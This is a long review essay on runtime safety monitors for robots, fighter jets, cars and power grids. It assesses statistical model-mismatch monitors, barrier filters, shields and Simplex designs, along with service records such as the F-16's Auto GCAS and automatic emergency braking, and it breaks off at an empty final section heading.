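At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next state. The monitor observes which state occurs and scores the prediction. One option is the Brier score, where lower is better. It adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, which is 1 for the state that occurred and 0 for the others. In the wheel example, the prediction scores 0.0002 if the wheel doesn't lock during braking and 1.96 if it does. The monitor averages the scores and calculates an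 interval for the average score expected under the real, unknown probabilities.

An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid at one moment chosen in advance, but a monitor checks its estimate after every step and so has many chances to be wrong. Henzinger and colleagues use a wider interval that contains the true average at every step of an unlimited run, with a probability that the user chooses. The wider interval delays the monitor's verdict. If that probability is 95% and the scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, the interval from their formula is about ±0.43 after 100 observations and ±0.09 after 1,000, on a scale from 0 to 2. After 10 observations, it is wider than the whole scale.

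Some systems are harder to predict than others, which makes a single model's score hard to interpret, so a second version of the monitor compares two models on the same data. The researchers tested it on eight simulated systems from the benchmark suite of PRISM, a program for verifying probabilistic models. They corrupted each system's true model in two ways and compared each corrupted model with four reference models, including the true one. For models with inverted probabilities, which made rare events common, the monitor needed about 30 to 80 observations on average to reach a verdict. For models with added random noise, it needed between 63 and 562. In 4 of the 32 comparisons with noisy models, it had reached no verdict after 1,000 observations, and three of these were comparisons with the true model.

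Only some prediction errors matter for safety. In one example, the model lacks two transitions, one of which is harmless. The other leads out of a region that is permanently safe according to the model, and reduces the real chance of staying safe from 90% to zero. A weighted monitor, which gives more weight to departures from that region, detected this mismatch sooner than the unweighted one. The designer has to choose the weights, and the paper offers no general method for deriving them from a safety requirement.

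A monitor can also be too sensitive. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) points out that a model learned from data is almost certainly wrong in some detail, so engineers learn little from an alarm that only confirms this. The paper therefore focuses on robust models, which allow a range of probabilities. An alarm then means that the true probabilities are outside the range, which is more useful, but the problem of choosing the range remains.

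### Unfamiliar input and wrong answers

Neural networks that interpret camera images usually have no plant model to check. Many monitors for them detect unfamiliar images, meaning ones unlike the training data. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that this is the wrong thing to detect, because a network can be right about unfamiliar images and wrong about familiar ones. When they doubled the brightness of test images, one classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%. A monitor that rejected all the brightened images would discard four correct answers for every error it caught.

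They then simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar images, using 27 test datasets and two networks. Even when those images showed kinds of object the network had never learned, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most tests. It did worse on altered images and on images manipulated to deceive the network.

The 7% figure could be optimistic for ordinary operation, because it depends on how many unfamiliar images the test contains. Suppose a classifier is 94% accurate on familiar images and one image in a hundred is unfamiliar. It makes about six errors on the 99 familiar images and one on the unfamiliar image, so the perfect detector catches one error out of seven.

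Guérin and colleagues recommend judging monitors by the wrong predictions they catch. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) adopts this criterion for aircraft that land by camera. For the same task, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes discarding a prediction when the internal features on which the network normally relies are absent, even if the image looks normal and the output is confident. This could catch some errors on familiar-looking images, but not the robot's error at the glass wall, where the laser correctly measures the distance to the bricks behind the glass.

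### When the mismatch does not appear in the measurements

All these methods can detect a mismatch only if it affects something they measure. Henzinger and colleagues assume that the monitor can observe the system's complete state. Zheng and colleagues note that engineers can verify some properties at design time that no monitor can check directly during operation.

Defenders can reply that a hidden variable usually affects a measured one. Mitsch and Platzer use this to handle actuators whose real effect can't be measured directly. For example, a car can estimate its true acceleration from the change in its speed. Similarly, the robot's model leaves out voltage, but if the brake computer restarts, the robot stops slowing down and the monitor can detect the discrepancy at the next measurement. This reply works well for many faults in the machine itself, since they tend to change how it moves.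 It is much weaker for hazards in the surroundings, such as the glass wall, which doesn't affect the robot's motion until the robot touches it.

### Detection delay and time to harm

The delay in alignment monitoring comes from collecting the observations, and computing time is hardly a problem. On a laptop-class processor, each step took about 260 microseconds for a prediction with a million possible values, or more than 3,000 steps a second.

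| Observations needed | At 10 per second | At 100 per second | At 1,000 per second | Distance the robot covers at 100 per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 s | 0.3 s | 0.03 s | 3 m |
| 300 | 30 s | 3 s | 0.3 s | 30 m |
| 560 | 56 s | 5.6 s | 0.56 s | 56 m |

The robot needs 22 m to stop on the wet floor. If the monitor needs 300 observations at 100 per second, it takes 3 seconds to collect them, so the relevant evidence has to start arriving at least 52 m from the wall. In a grid control room where measurements refresh every 4 seconds, 300 observations take 20 minutes. In April 2025, the Iberian grid collapsed within about half a minute of its first large generator losses.

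Sampling faster helps only if the extra measurements contain new information about the mismatch. If the model understates how often the wheels lock, only braking events provide that information, and a robot that brakes twice a minute takes two and a half hours to produce 300 of them.

Defenders reply that large mismatches need far fewer observations. A ModelPlex monitor can react to one pair of measurements, a delay of 0.01 s at 100 measurements per second. Statistical monitors are better suited to slow changes such as worn tyres, where a delay of hours may not matter. Both points are fair, but neither applies to a fault that first appears during the emergency, such as the wet floor if the robot has not tested its brakes earlier.

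*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that designers specify a signal, an update rate, a threshold, a response and a deadline for each monitored assumption. The deadline is the most useful of these because designers can compare it with the detection delay before they build anything. The paper also recommends watching for gradual signs of trouble, such as a safety filter that intervenes increasingly often.

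### A fallback that relies on the same model

Detecting a mismatch early enough to respond is of little use if the fallback depends on the assumption that has just failed. On the wet floor, the monitor may correctly detect that the brakes are weaker than modelled, but then trigger a braking fallback that relies on the modelled braking strength.

Mitsch and Platzer (2018) prove two results about recovery. The first covers bad controller commands. The fallback can replace such a command before it has any physical effect, and safety follows because the plant model still holds. The second covers violations of the plant model itself. It assumes that the fallback starts from the last state that agreed with the model, and that the machine then follows the original equations again. A real monitor detects the violation one measurement later, when the machine is in a different state and the equations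 may still be wrong.

The prediction monitor is the main answer to this problem. It leaves enough margin for one more cycle of bounded deviation, so the fallback starts inside the safe set. Designers can also give the fallback separate equipment or a more pessimistic model than the main controller's. Even then, the fallback depends on an accurate view of the surroundings. In 2023, for example, a Cruise driverless car pulled over after a collision and dragged a pedestrian who was underneath it.

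A milder response can help if the warning comes early. If the robot slows to 5 m/s at the first sign of slipping, it can stop on the wet floor in 6 m instead of 22 m. If a voltage drop releases the brakes completely, the lower speed reduces the force of the impact, but the robot still needs another way to stop.

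## Experiments that give the monitor a wrong model

Experiments can measure what happens when the assumptions of a safety proof fail. Researchers have run monitors on robots that were heavier than their models assumed, walked on slippery slopes or responded more slowly than the equations predicted. The results depended mainly on how much margin the design had and whether the researchers had measured the mismatch before choosing that margin.

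### A humanoid that weighs more than its model

Lee and colleagues tested their safety filter on TOCABI, a humanoid robot about 1.8 m tall. In simulation, they made every part of the body 20% heavier than in the controller's model and told both hands to follow circles that passed through the torso. Without the filter, the left hand went more than 5 cm into the torso. In a second test, where the robot stepped sideways, the feet overlapped by more than 3 cm. Neither happened with the filter on.

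In the hand test, a standard barrier filter, which makes no allowance for disturbances, prevented only about half of the collisions, whatever the value of α (the constant that limits how fast the robot may approach a boundary). So did a filter that acts on accelerations and relies on the full equations of motion. The new filter prevented all collisions at its most cautious setting, as long as α was no higher than 30 per second. Above that, its commands became jerky near the boundary and collisions returned. No run in the comparison used the correct masses, so it does not separate the effect of the extra weight from that of ordinary tracking errors.

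A second parameter, ε, determines how cautious the filter is. Under the filter's inequality, a hand approaching a fixed obstacle must stop at a distance proportional to 1/(αε), so raising ε from 30 to 50 with α unchanged shortens this distance by 40%.

This change made the difference on the real robot, which weighed 102 kg although its model added up to 96 kg. An operator with a virtual-reality system used the robot's hand to move paper cups past a small box. With ε at 30, the operator steered the hand towards the box four times, and the barrier function never fell below zero. With ε at 50, it fell below zero in all three attempts. The filter represents the hand and the box as spheres, and these overlapped by up to 8 cm. (The sphere around the box extends almost 4 cm beyond its corners, so an overlap does not always mean contact.)

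The filter therefore handled the 6% error in mass at one setting but not at the other, on the same robot. In theory, a small enough ε will work, but the researchers found a suitable value by tuning. That value may not suit other tasks, since the filter failed to prevent some collisions in the simulated hand test with ε set to 30.

### Shields that learn their probabilities

The wrong number in a probabilistic shield's model is usually a probability. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) describes a shield that starts without the probabilities and estimates them while a software agent learns by trial and error. The designer supplies only a graph of which states can follow which. For each possible transition, the software keeps a range of probabilities that narrows as data accumulate. If the estimated risk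 of an action is between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a cautious shield blocks the action and an optimistic one allows it.

The researchers ran each configuration 100 times in five simulated environments. In one, where the agent collects rewards near a gravity well, its final policy led to a violation in 99.2% of episodes without a shield and 3.9% with the cautious adaptive shield. With this shield, the rate in the other four environments ranged from zero to 8.3%, and was highest in a task where an aircraft must avoid another that climbs and descends at random. The shield's limit was a 5% risk over the next 100 steps, but in this task it rarely found an action that met the limit, and otherwise allowed the least risky ones available.

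The shield's model is at its worst before the first update, which came after 1,000 episodes. Until then, the cautious shield treats almost every action as unsafe and permits only those that seem least bad. In most of the environments, this led to about as many total violations during training as a shield that had the true probabilities from the start. But a cautious shield can stop the agent from collecting the data that would correct the model, so the researchers let the agent ignore the shield and act at random in 5% of steps.

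More frequent updates did not reliably make the agent safer. In the aircraft task, the final policy was unsafe in 12.9% of episodes when updates came every 250 episodes, and in 7.0% when they came every 2,000. Cautious estimates did not always help. Brorholt and colleagues explain that an agent may find a mediocre route early and use it often, which narrows the ranges along that route. Better routes still have wider ranges and so look more dangerous, and the shield then keeps the agent on the mediocre one.

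A shield can also fail because it doesn't look far enough ahead. In another environment, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but risky one and then follows it for 100 steps. With a lookahead of up to 75 steps, the agent took the risky road and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe. With a lookahead of 100 steps, no episodes were unsafe.

### A slope that the filter ignores

Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*, sent a four-legged Unitree GO2 robot along a course 3 m long and 1 m wide. The course included a wooden ramp that sloped to one side and had slippery plates on it, so the robot tended to slide sideways as it walked at 1 m/s. The plant model included only the robot's position and heading, the commanded speeds and a random disturbance, and left out slope and friction.

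The researchers compared three controllers. The one without a filter consistently left the course, and so did the one whose barrier filter assumed zero disturbance. The third used a filter that allowed for random disturbances, based on 5,000 time steps of data from the same course. It succeeded in 4 of 5 runs.

A designer who had not noticed the slope would have used something like the zero-disturbance filter, which made little difference. The successful filter had no equation for the slope either, but its data included the slope's effects. The experiment therefore supports measuring a disturbance even if nobody can model its cause. It does not test the filter on a ramp that the robot had never walked on.

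The filter's formal guarantee is also weak. The simulations allowed each step up to a 10% chance of breaking the barrier condition, which guarantees only a 12% (0.9²⁰) chance that a whole 20-step run is safe. The simulated robot did far better than that in 400 runs per method, but the theory assumes that the disturbance has the same distribution everywhere, which may not hold on a ramp. The filter can also allow for only a limited amount of disturbance. In a simulated corridor that extended 0.5 m to either side of the robot's path, no command satisfied the condition once the random sideways movement reached a standard deviation of 0.13 m per step.

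### Negative barrier values without collisions

A barrier function can fall below zero without a collision if the designer leaves space between the edge of the safe set and the obstacle. *ORN-CBF* (Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig, 2025) describes a filter for a ground robot that moves at a constant 1 m/s and can only steer. A neural network, trained on simulated data, computes the barrier function from a map of nearby obstacles. On the real robot, the barrier value occasionally fell slightly below zero, which the researchers attribute to model mismatch and measurement noise. A small buffer zone prevented collisions, and all ten runs succeeded.

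Three planners without this filter succeeded in two, four and seven of their ten runs. The gap between seven and ten could be due to chance. If two methods are equally reliable and three of their 20 runs fail, all three failures will fall on one particular method about one time in ten. Every method also ran on the same robot, so the experiment ranks the methods but does not show how any of them responds to a growing mismatch. Derajić and colleagues assume that obstacles stand still, and do not consider obstacles that suddenly appear from behind others.

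*Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions* (Harms, Jacquet and Alexis, 2025) reports similar dips in the barrier value during two flights. The quadrotor had to keep its centre at least 0.5 m from every obstacle point on its map. In a cluttered hallway, it flew on a constant forward command until it reached a dead end, where it hovered. In a forest with a slight wind, an operator tried to crash it into trees and the ground. The barrier value dipped slightly below zero in the hallway and often fell below zero in the forest, but the quadrotor kept the required distance in both flights.

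Such a dip differs from the overlap in the humanoid test because the quadrotor's barrier function combines distance with speed and acceleration. It can become negative when the aircraft approaches a tree too fast, well before it gets too close. The function also merges hundreds of obstacle points into one value that is deliberately a little lower than the worst of them. In the hallway, every separate condition held even when the combined value was negative.

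These reserves worked, and a designer could reasonably count them as part of the safety system. But they make it harder to tell how wrong the model was. If the robot never hit anything, the filter may have kept it inside its safe set, or may have repeatedly let it out by less than the buffer. For designing the next vehicle, it would be more useful to know how far the robot left the safe set each time, relative to the buffer, than how many collisions it had.

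### One Simplex design at three levels of realism

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* takes a Simplex design from ideal equations to a real delivery robot, which must stay within 1 m of its planned path on a pavement. The researchers inject a fault by reversing the untrusted controller's steering.

Simplex is meant to handle such faults, so the mismatch is in the robot's motion. In the plant model, the robot reaches the commanded speed and turning rate instantly, and its wheels never slip.

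The researchers first simulated the same equations they had used to calculate the safe set. The monitor predicted the robot's state one control period (0.05 s) ahead. In 4,000 runs with various trusted controllers, the robot never strayed more than 0.98 m from the path. They then moved to Gazebo, a more realistic simulator, and added wheel slip, a noisy motion sensor and position updates only once a second. Finally, they repeated the test on the real robot. In both later stages, they also tested longer prediction horizons.

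| Prediction horizon | Largest deviation in Gazebo, circular path | Largest deviation of the real robot | Violations on the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 3.28 m | 11.44 m | 27 in 48 interventions |
| 0.25 s | 1.22 m | 2.31 m | 36 in 58 |
| 0.5 s | 0.81 m | 1.11 m | 3 in 129 |
| 0.75 s | 0.47 m | 0.68 m | 0 in 70 |

With the horizon that was sufficient for the ideal equations, the real robot ended up as far as 11 m from its path. A longer horizon adds a safety margin in time, because the monitor predicts the effects of the bad command further ahead and so switches to the trusted controller sooner. For the braking robot on the wet floor, triggering the brakes 1 s earlier would provide the missing 10 m. This works for slip and slow response because they delay the trusted controller by a limited amount of time. No horizon would help if a motor failed and the trusted controller could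 no longer steer.

The Gazebo tests had pointed to the 0.5 s horizon before the researchers tried it on the real robot. With either of two trusted controllers on its own, the robot had 86 interventions and no violations. When the monitor could also switch from one trusted controller to the other, there were 3 violations in 43 interventions, all when it switched directly to the faster controller during a recovery. The Gazebo tests had given the right margin for each controller alone but had not revealed the problem with switching between them.

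The researchers then used a neural network as the untrusted controller on an urban route, with a horizon of 0.6 s. In three runs, the robot stayed within 0.41 m of its path. The monitor intervened only about once per run, and briefly, so these runs are better evidence of the network's performance than of the monitor's. The researchers propose adding slip, delays and acceleration limits to the plant model so that designers can calculate the horizon instead of finding it by trial.

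### Learning the structure of the model

In the most extreme case, the monitor starts with no useful model. In *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022) do not assume that the designer knows which states can follow which. Their agent explores slippery grid worlds and records what it observes. An algorithm arranges the recorded sequences into a tree, then merges points whose later observations look statistically alike. The software uses the resulting compact probabilistic model to compute a shield. The shielded agent collects more data, and the cycle repeats.

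The first model has a single state, and the first shield permits every action, so during the first round the agent is no safer than it would be without a shield. Tappler and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prevent violations without some knowledge of the dynamics. Later shields prevented many violations as the models improved.

This method can discover a transition that no designer thought of, which the adaptive shield of Brorholt and colleagues cannot do because its graph is fixed. But the agent usually has to experience the dangerous transition before the shield can guard against it. The designer also still decides which observations matter for safety. If the braking robot's designer left out supply voltage, the algorithm could learn that the brakes sometimes release, but not that low voltage gives advance warning.

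A change in the environment is a harder problem for both methods. Brorholt and colleagues assume the environment stays the same, and both methods pool all the data they have collected. Suppose a robot's wheels have locked in 1% of 10,000 brakings, and the floor then becomes wet and the rate rises to 10%. After another 1,000 brakings, the pooled estimate is 200 in 11,000, or 1.8%. If the shield reacts at 5%, it will do so only after 8,000 brakings on the wet floor. Discarding old data would speed this up, but the ranges would be wider because the estimates would rest on fewer observations.

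### Kinds of departure in the seven studies

The table sorts the studies by the five ways reality can depart from a model. "Deliberate" means the researchers introduced the departure or built the test around it. "Incidental" means the departure came with the hardware or the test site, and nobody varied it separately.

| Test | Wrong number | Missing variable or interaction | False state estimate | Behaviour of others | Ineffective fallback |
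|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | deliberate | incidental | incidental | no | no |
| Adaptive shield | deliberate | no | no | probabilities only | no |
| Quadruped on a ramp | no | deliberate | no | no | no |
| Ground robot with learned filter | incidental | incidental | incidental | no | no |
| Quadrotor | incidental | incidental | incidental | no | no |
| Delivery robot with Simplex | incidental | deliberate | deliberate | no | incidental |
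| Shield from learned automata | deliberate | deliberate | no | no | no |

The tests on the ramp and with the delivery robot support the theoretical result that a margin can cover not only wrong numbers but also structure missing from the model, provided the effect of that structure is known and limited. In both cases, the missing element pushed the robot sideways or slowed its response, and the robot could still carry out the corrective command. Studies that varied only numbers would support only the claim that a margin can cover a wrong number.

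None of the physical tests took that ability away, for example by cutting power to a motor, freezing a sensor at its last reading or sending a second robot towards the first. Such tests would be easy to run on a small robot, and they would be closer to the case of the brake computer that restarts than adding another 20% to the mass would be. Most of the filters would probably fail them, because their proofs assume working actuators and known positions. How they fail still matters, because a filter that stops the robot when a sensor freezes is much better than one that steers it into a wall.

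### What the numbers of trials can establish

Most of the hardware results come from only a few runs, even for the conditions that the researchers tested. The last column below gives the highest failure rate compatible with each result at 95% confidence, assuming the trials were independent and run under the same conditions.

| Test | Failures | Failure rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| Quadruped, filter with disturbance data | 1 in 5 | 66% |
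| Humanoid, ε = 30 | 0 in 4 | 53% |
| Ground robot, learned filter | 0 in 10 | 26% |
| Delivery robot, 0.75 s horizon | 0 in 70 | 4% |
| Delivery robot, simulation with matched model | 0 in 4,000 | 0.07% |

Small trials can reveal a large effect, but they cannot show that failures are rare. Three violations in three attempts are enough to reject the humanoid's looser setting, and the delivery robot's 27 violations in 48 interventions are more than enough to reject its shortest horizon. To show with the same confidence that a monitor fails less than once in 1,000 uses, researchers would need about 3,000 consecutive uses without a failure, far more than any of the hardware tests included.

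Many trials do not help if they all use the wrong model. The strongest statistical result in the table comes from the delivery robot's simulation, where the monitor predicted 0.05 s ahead and its equations matched the plant model exactly. When the monitor predicted equally far ahead on the real robot, more than half of the interventions ended in a violation.

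## The service record of automatic safety overrides

The robot experiments produced a few hundred interventions at most. Fighter jets, cars and power grids have used runtime monitors in daily service for years, and their records are the best evidence that automatic overrides prevent accidents. In these cases the plant model usually includes the hazard, such as the ground, the car ahead or a shortage of power.

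### A recovery path over a terrain map

Fighter pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground because they have lost consciousness in a tight turn, cannot tell which way is up, or are concentrating on a target. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), NASA and the manufacturer Lockheed Martin developed Auto GCAS to prevent these crashes, and it entered service on F-16s in 2014.

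The system takes the jet's position and motion from its navigation equipment and looks up the surrounding ground in a stored terrain database. It then uses a model of the aircraft's performance to project the path the jet would follow if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at 5g. If that path is about to touch the terrain, the system takes control and flies the recovery, although the pilot can override it, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. The braking robot's monitor applies the same test when it checks whether full braking could still stop the robot.

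A jet that dives at speed *v* and angle γ, then pulls up with lift equal to *n* times its weight, loses a height of (*v*²/*g*) × ln[(*n* − cos γ)/(*n* − 1)] before it is level, assuming constant speed. At 500 knots in a 45-degree dive, a 5g pull takes about 1,560 feet. If the jet first needs a second to roll upright, it loses another 600 feet, so the recovery must begin at least 2,160 feet above flat ground. A jet that could manage only 4g would need about 500 feet more, so a monitor that assumed 5g would act too late. Engineers can measure an F-16's performance in flight tests, and terrain doesn't move, so this model is much easier to get right than a model of wet floors.

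Hobbs and colleagues describe a 2016 rescue by Auto GCAS over Arizona. A student pilot passed out while turning at nearly 9g and more than 400 knots. His instructor radioed him three times to recover. By their account, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up at the time of the third call, and the jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The calculation would have been the same for a distracted or disoriented pilot, because it depends on where the aircraft is going, not why. This lets runtime monitors deal with causes that nobody anticipated, provided those causes lead to a danger the model can predict.

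### Who counts the saves

Automatic ground collision avoidance had saved four pilots by 2016, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. After another save in July 2020, AFRL put the total at 11 pilots and 10 aircraft. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, while the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, counts 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) repeats Lockheed Martin's figure.

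When Tal Galaor, the head of Lockheed Martin in Israel, announced in December 2026 that Israel's F-16s would get the ground collision avoidance system, she still said it had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The published total has not changed for three years, perhaps because there have been no further saves or because nobody has updated the figure.

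Counting a save means judging that the jet would otherwise have crashed, and the organisations that do the counting also developed the system. The design makes this judgement easier, because Auto GCAS manoeuvres only after the point at which a pilot would normally have acted, so few of its interventions should pre-empt a pilot who was about to pull up. In the Arizona case, Lockheed Martin says that the student regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled harder himself. Without the system, he would very probably have hit the ground.

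AFRL also states that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these crashes, but does not show how it got that number. The 12 saves are too few to establish it. Even if the system had never failed, 12 successes in 12 attempts would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as low as 78%. Supporting 98% in the same way would take about 149 consecutive successes. The estimate presumably rests on other evidence, such as reconstructions of earlier crashes. If it is right, and every F-16 had the system, it would prevent about 74% of pilot deaths, because a quarter of those deaths have other causes.

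Calculating a success rate also requires a count of failures, which neither developer reports alongside its count of saves. Kevin Price, a former F-16 pilot at AFRL, said that Auto GCAS had "essentially solved the issue of ground collisions" for the F-16 versions that first received it. That suggests few or no failures, but it would be easier to check if the Air Force published a list of every ground collision with the status of Auto GCAS on the aircraft involved.

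### Two crashes with faulty navigation

In December 2020 an F-16C crashed into a forest in Michigan at more than 600 knots, killing its pilot, who had become disoriented at night near cloud. The jet did not have Auto GCAS, so the accident was not a failure of the system and might look like an argument for fitting it. The *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2021) calculates that when the jet was in a 45-degree dive at 7,500 feet above sea level, an immediate 7g recovery would have taken about 2,000 feet, and a 4g recovery 3,500 to 4,000 feet. A 5g recovery would have taken a distance between the two.

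The jet did have an older function that warns the pilot when the height above the ground falls to what a 4g pull-up needs plus a buffer. It gets this height from a radar altimeter on the underside of the aircraft, which cannot track the ground at extreme pitch or bank angles. The steep, banked dive that endangered the jet therefore also prevented the warning.

Auto GCAS might have had a similar problem on that flight. AFRL says Auto GCAS relies on GPS and a terrain database. The jet's GPS receiver was tracking no satellites, and the pilot had been trying to realign the inertial navigation system, a procedure that begins with switching it off.

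Another F-16C crashed off South Korea in December 2023 after its combined GPS and inertial unit failed in bad weather and the pilot lost his primary instruments. Seventh Air Force's *Navigation system failure, severe weather, spatial disorientation lead to F-16C crash* attributes the crash to this failure. The pilot became disoriented and ejected at 1,730 feet, according to Defense News' *Here's what caused an Air Force F-16 jet crash off South Korea* (2024).

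In both accidents, bad navigation data helped disorient the pilot, and the same fault could have left Auto GCAS without the position data it needs. The system is designed not to intervene without that data, which leaves the pilot unprotected. An effectiveness estimate that treated navigation faults and disorientation as unrelated would be too high for flights like these.

### Emergency braking and its comparison group

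The evidence for automatic emergency braking in cars is much stronger, because millions of similar cars without it provide a comparison. In the United States, carmakers and the road safety regulator NHTSA pool their data in the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS). Its *Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025) combines equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police crash reports from 16 states.

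To allow for how much each group of cars was on the road, the researchers counted the crashes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind, assuming that a car's own emergency braking has no effect on these. Cars with the system ran into the vehicle ahead 115,248 times and were hit from behind 364,432 times, a ratio of 0.32. For cars without it, the figures were 467,649 and 618,350, a ratio of 0.76. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives 0.42, an apparent reduction of 58%.

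After adjusting for differences such as driver age, weather and model year, PARTS puts the reduction at 49%, with a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 50%. The reduction rose from 46% for model years 2015 to 2017 to 52% for 2021 to 2023. Adjustment matters far more for pedestrians and other people outside vehicles. For them, the reduction appears to be 26% from the raw counts, nearly three times the adjusted estimate of 9%, which has an interval of 3% to 14%.

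Every car with automatic braking also had collision warnings, so the 49% estimate does not separate the effect of the override from the effect of the warnings. The estimate may also understate the effect of a system that is switched on, since PARTS knew which cars had automatic braking but not whether the driver had turned it off.

Needless interventions could distort the result in the other direction. If a car brakes hard without cause and is hit from behind, the crash goes into the comparison count and makes emergency braking look more effective. If needless braking raised that count by 5%, for example, a measured reduction of 49% would correspond to a true reduction of 46%. The distortion is probably small, because a method based on mileage gave a reduction of 50%, against 48% for the established method. NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety* reports both figures,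 along with a 55% reduction in crashes that caused moderate or worse injuries.

PARTS found emergency braking less effective in bad weather or on wet roads, in the dark, on curves, and when the vehicle ahead was a motorcycle, bus or large truck. Rain can reduce tyre grip and obscure the sensors at the same time, so the statistics do not show whether poor braking or poor perception made the system less effective.

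### Pedestrians in reflective clothing

Fleet-wide averages can also hide a hazard that some systems miss completely. *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025) tested three 2023 car models at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. The cars drove at 25 mph toward an adult dummy crossing the road at night. The researchers varied the dummy's clothing and the street lighting, running 167 trials under 26 conditions.

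The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of its 55 trials, and the Mazda CX-5 hit it in 88% of its 59. The Subaru Forester hit it once in 53 trials. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the average reduction in speed for each condition. The table shows the results with low beams, first without street lighting and then with 20 lux of street lighting, the level that federal guidance recommends for crosswalks.

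| Car | Black clothing | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips on black | White clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | 0%, 39% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 30%, 84% | 53%, 62% | 0%, 0% | 38%, 32% |
| Subaru Forester | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |

The strips marked the dummy's limbs and joints, a pattern that helps human drivers recognise a moving person. The Mazda slowed when the dummy wore plain black but never when it wore the strips. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the system may have detected separate segments instead of a whole person. Like the robot at the glass wall, the car had working brakes but a false state estimate.

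These collision rates do not apply to ordinary driving, because the researchers chose difficult conditions and tested only three car models. They also put the strips on black clothing, whereas road workers usually wear them on bright orange or yellow. The American motoring association AAA later tested four cars with the high-visibility clothing that roadside assistance crews wear. AASHTO Journal's *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving* reports that the clothing's effect at night ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection, and that overall night-time avoidance improved from zero in 2019 to 60% in 2025.

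Crash statistics would hardly reveal such a gap. Suppose that one endangered pedestrian in a hundred wears reflective strips and that cars never brake for those who do. If the systems prevent 9% of the other crashes, the overall reduction is 8.9%. The PARTS interval of 3% to 14% is far too wide to show that difference, even though the systems would not protect a road worker wearing the strips.

The dummies in the standard IIHS test wear black shirts and blue trousers. Kidd and Spivey warn that testing with dummies dressed alike may lead manufacturers to design their systems too narrowly, and they recommend varying the clothing. The 2023 Forester's results show that a production car could already handle such variation.

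### The cost of intervening needlessly

A car set to brake for anything that looks remotely like a person would also brake for shadows and signs. Emergencies are so rare that false alarms can far outnumber them even when the false alarm rate is low. Suppose a jet is about to hit the ground once every 100,000 flying hours, and its monitor intervenes needlessly once every 1,000. Pilots would get a hundred false recoveries for every real one, and many would switch the monitor off.

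This is why Auto GCAS waits until the last moment. An extra 500 feet of clearance would protect the jet in the earlier example, which can pull only 4g, but it would also make the system interrupt deliberate low flying. Engineers are still working on this trade-off, for example in *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025). The totals from AFRL and Lockheed Martin do not count needless recoveries, so they cannot show how well the present compromise works. Similarly, the PARTS estimate does not subtract the crashes that needless braking causes.

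### Load shedding in July 2021

In a power grid, even a justified intervention harms some customers. Under-frequency load shedding cuts off their power to keep the rest supplied. When demand exceeds generation, the spinning generators lose stored energy and slow down, which lowers the grid's frequency. Suppose this stored energy equals five seconds of demand and a 50 Hz grid suddenly loses 10% of its supply. The frequency then falls at 0.5 Hz per second and reaches 49 Hz after two seconds, far too quickly for an operator to respond. The frequency stops falling if automatic relays disconnect 10% of demand.

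On 24 July 2021, the Iberian Peninsula became separated from the rest of the continental European grid for about an hour. Automatic protection disconnected some customers, and the power system suffered no major damage. *Final report on the power system separation of Iberia from Continental Europe* (2022), published by ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators, gives an expert panel's conclusion that the defence plans functioned properly. The panel traced the incident to poor communication between the emergency services and the grid operator, a cause that no load-shedding relay models. As with the unconscious pilot, the monitor could still measure the resulting danger, and the fallback was suitable for it.

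The panel was more concerned about small generators on local networks, some of which disconnected during the incident. In the example, if the falling frequency disconnects another 4% of generation, shedding 10% of demand is no longer enough, and the frequency continues to fall at 0.2 Hz per second. The panel warned that generators that do not meet the technical rules could make such disturbances unmanageable, and asked regulators and network operators to enforce those rules.

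The separation tested the protection against only one shortage. Engineers have better grounds for confidence in it, because they understand how load and frequency interact and can simulate other shortages. But neither those simulations nor more successes against low frequency would show whether the protection works in an emergency that begins with a different variable, such as voltage. In April 2025, the same grid collapsed after its voltage rose too high.

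## Aircraft accidents outside the protection system's assumptions

Service records mostly cover hazards that a monitor's designers anticipated. Failures outside the designers' assumptions are much rarer, and the best evidence about them comes from accident investigations. An airliner's recorders store sensor readings, fault messages and control surface positions, which investigators can often use to reconstruct what a protection system did and when, to within a fraction of a second.

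### What an accident report can establish

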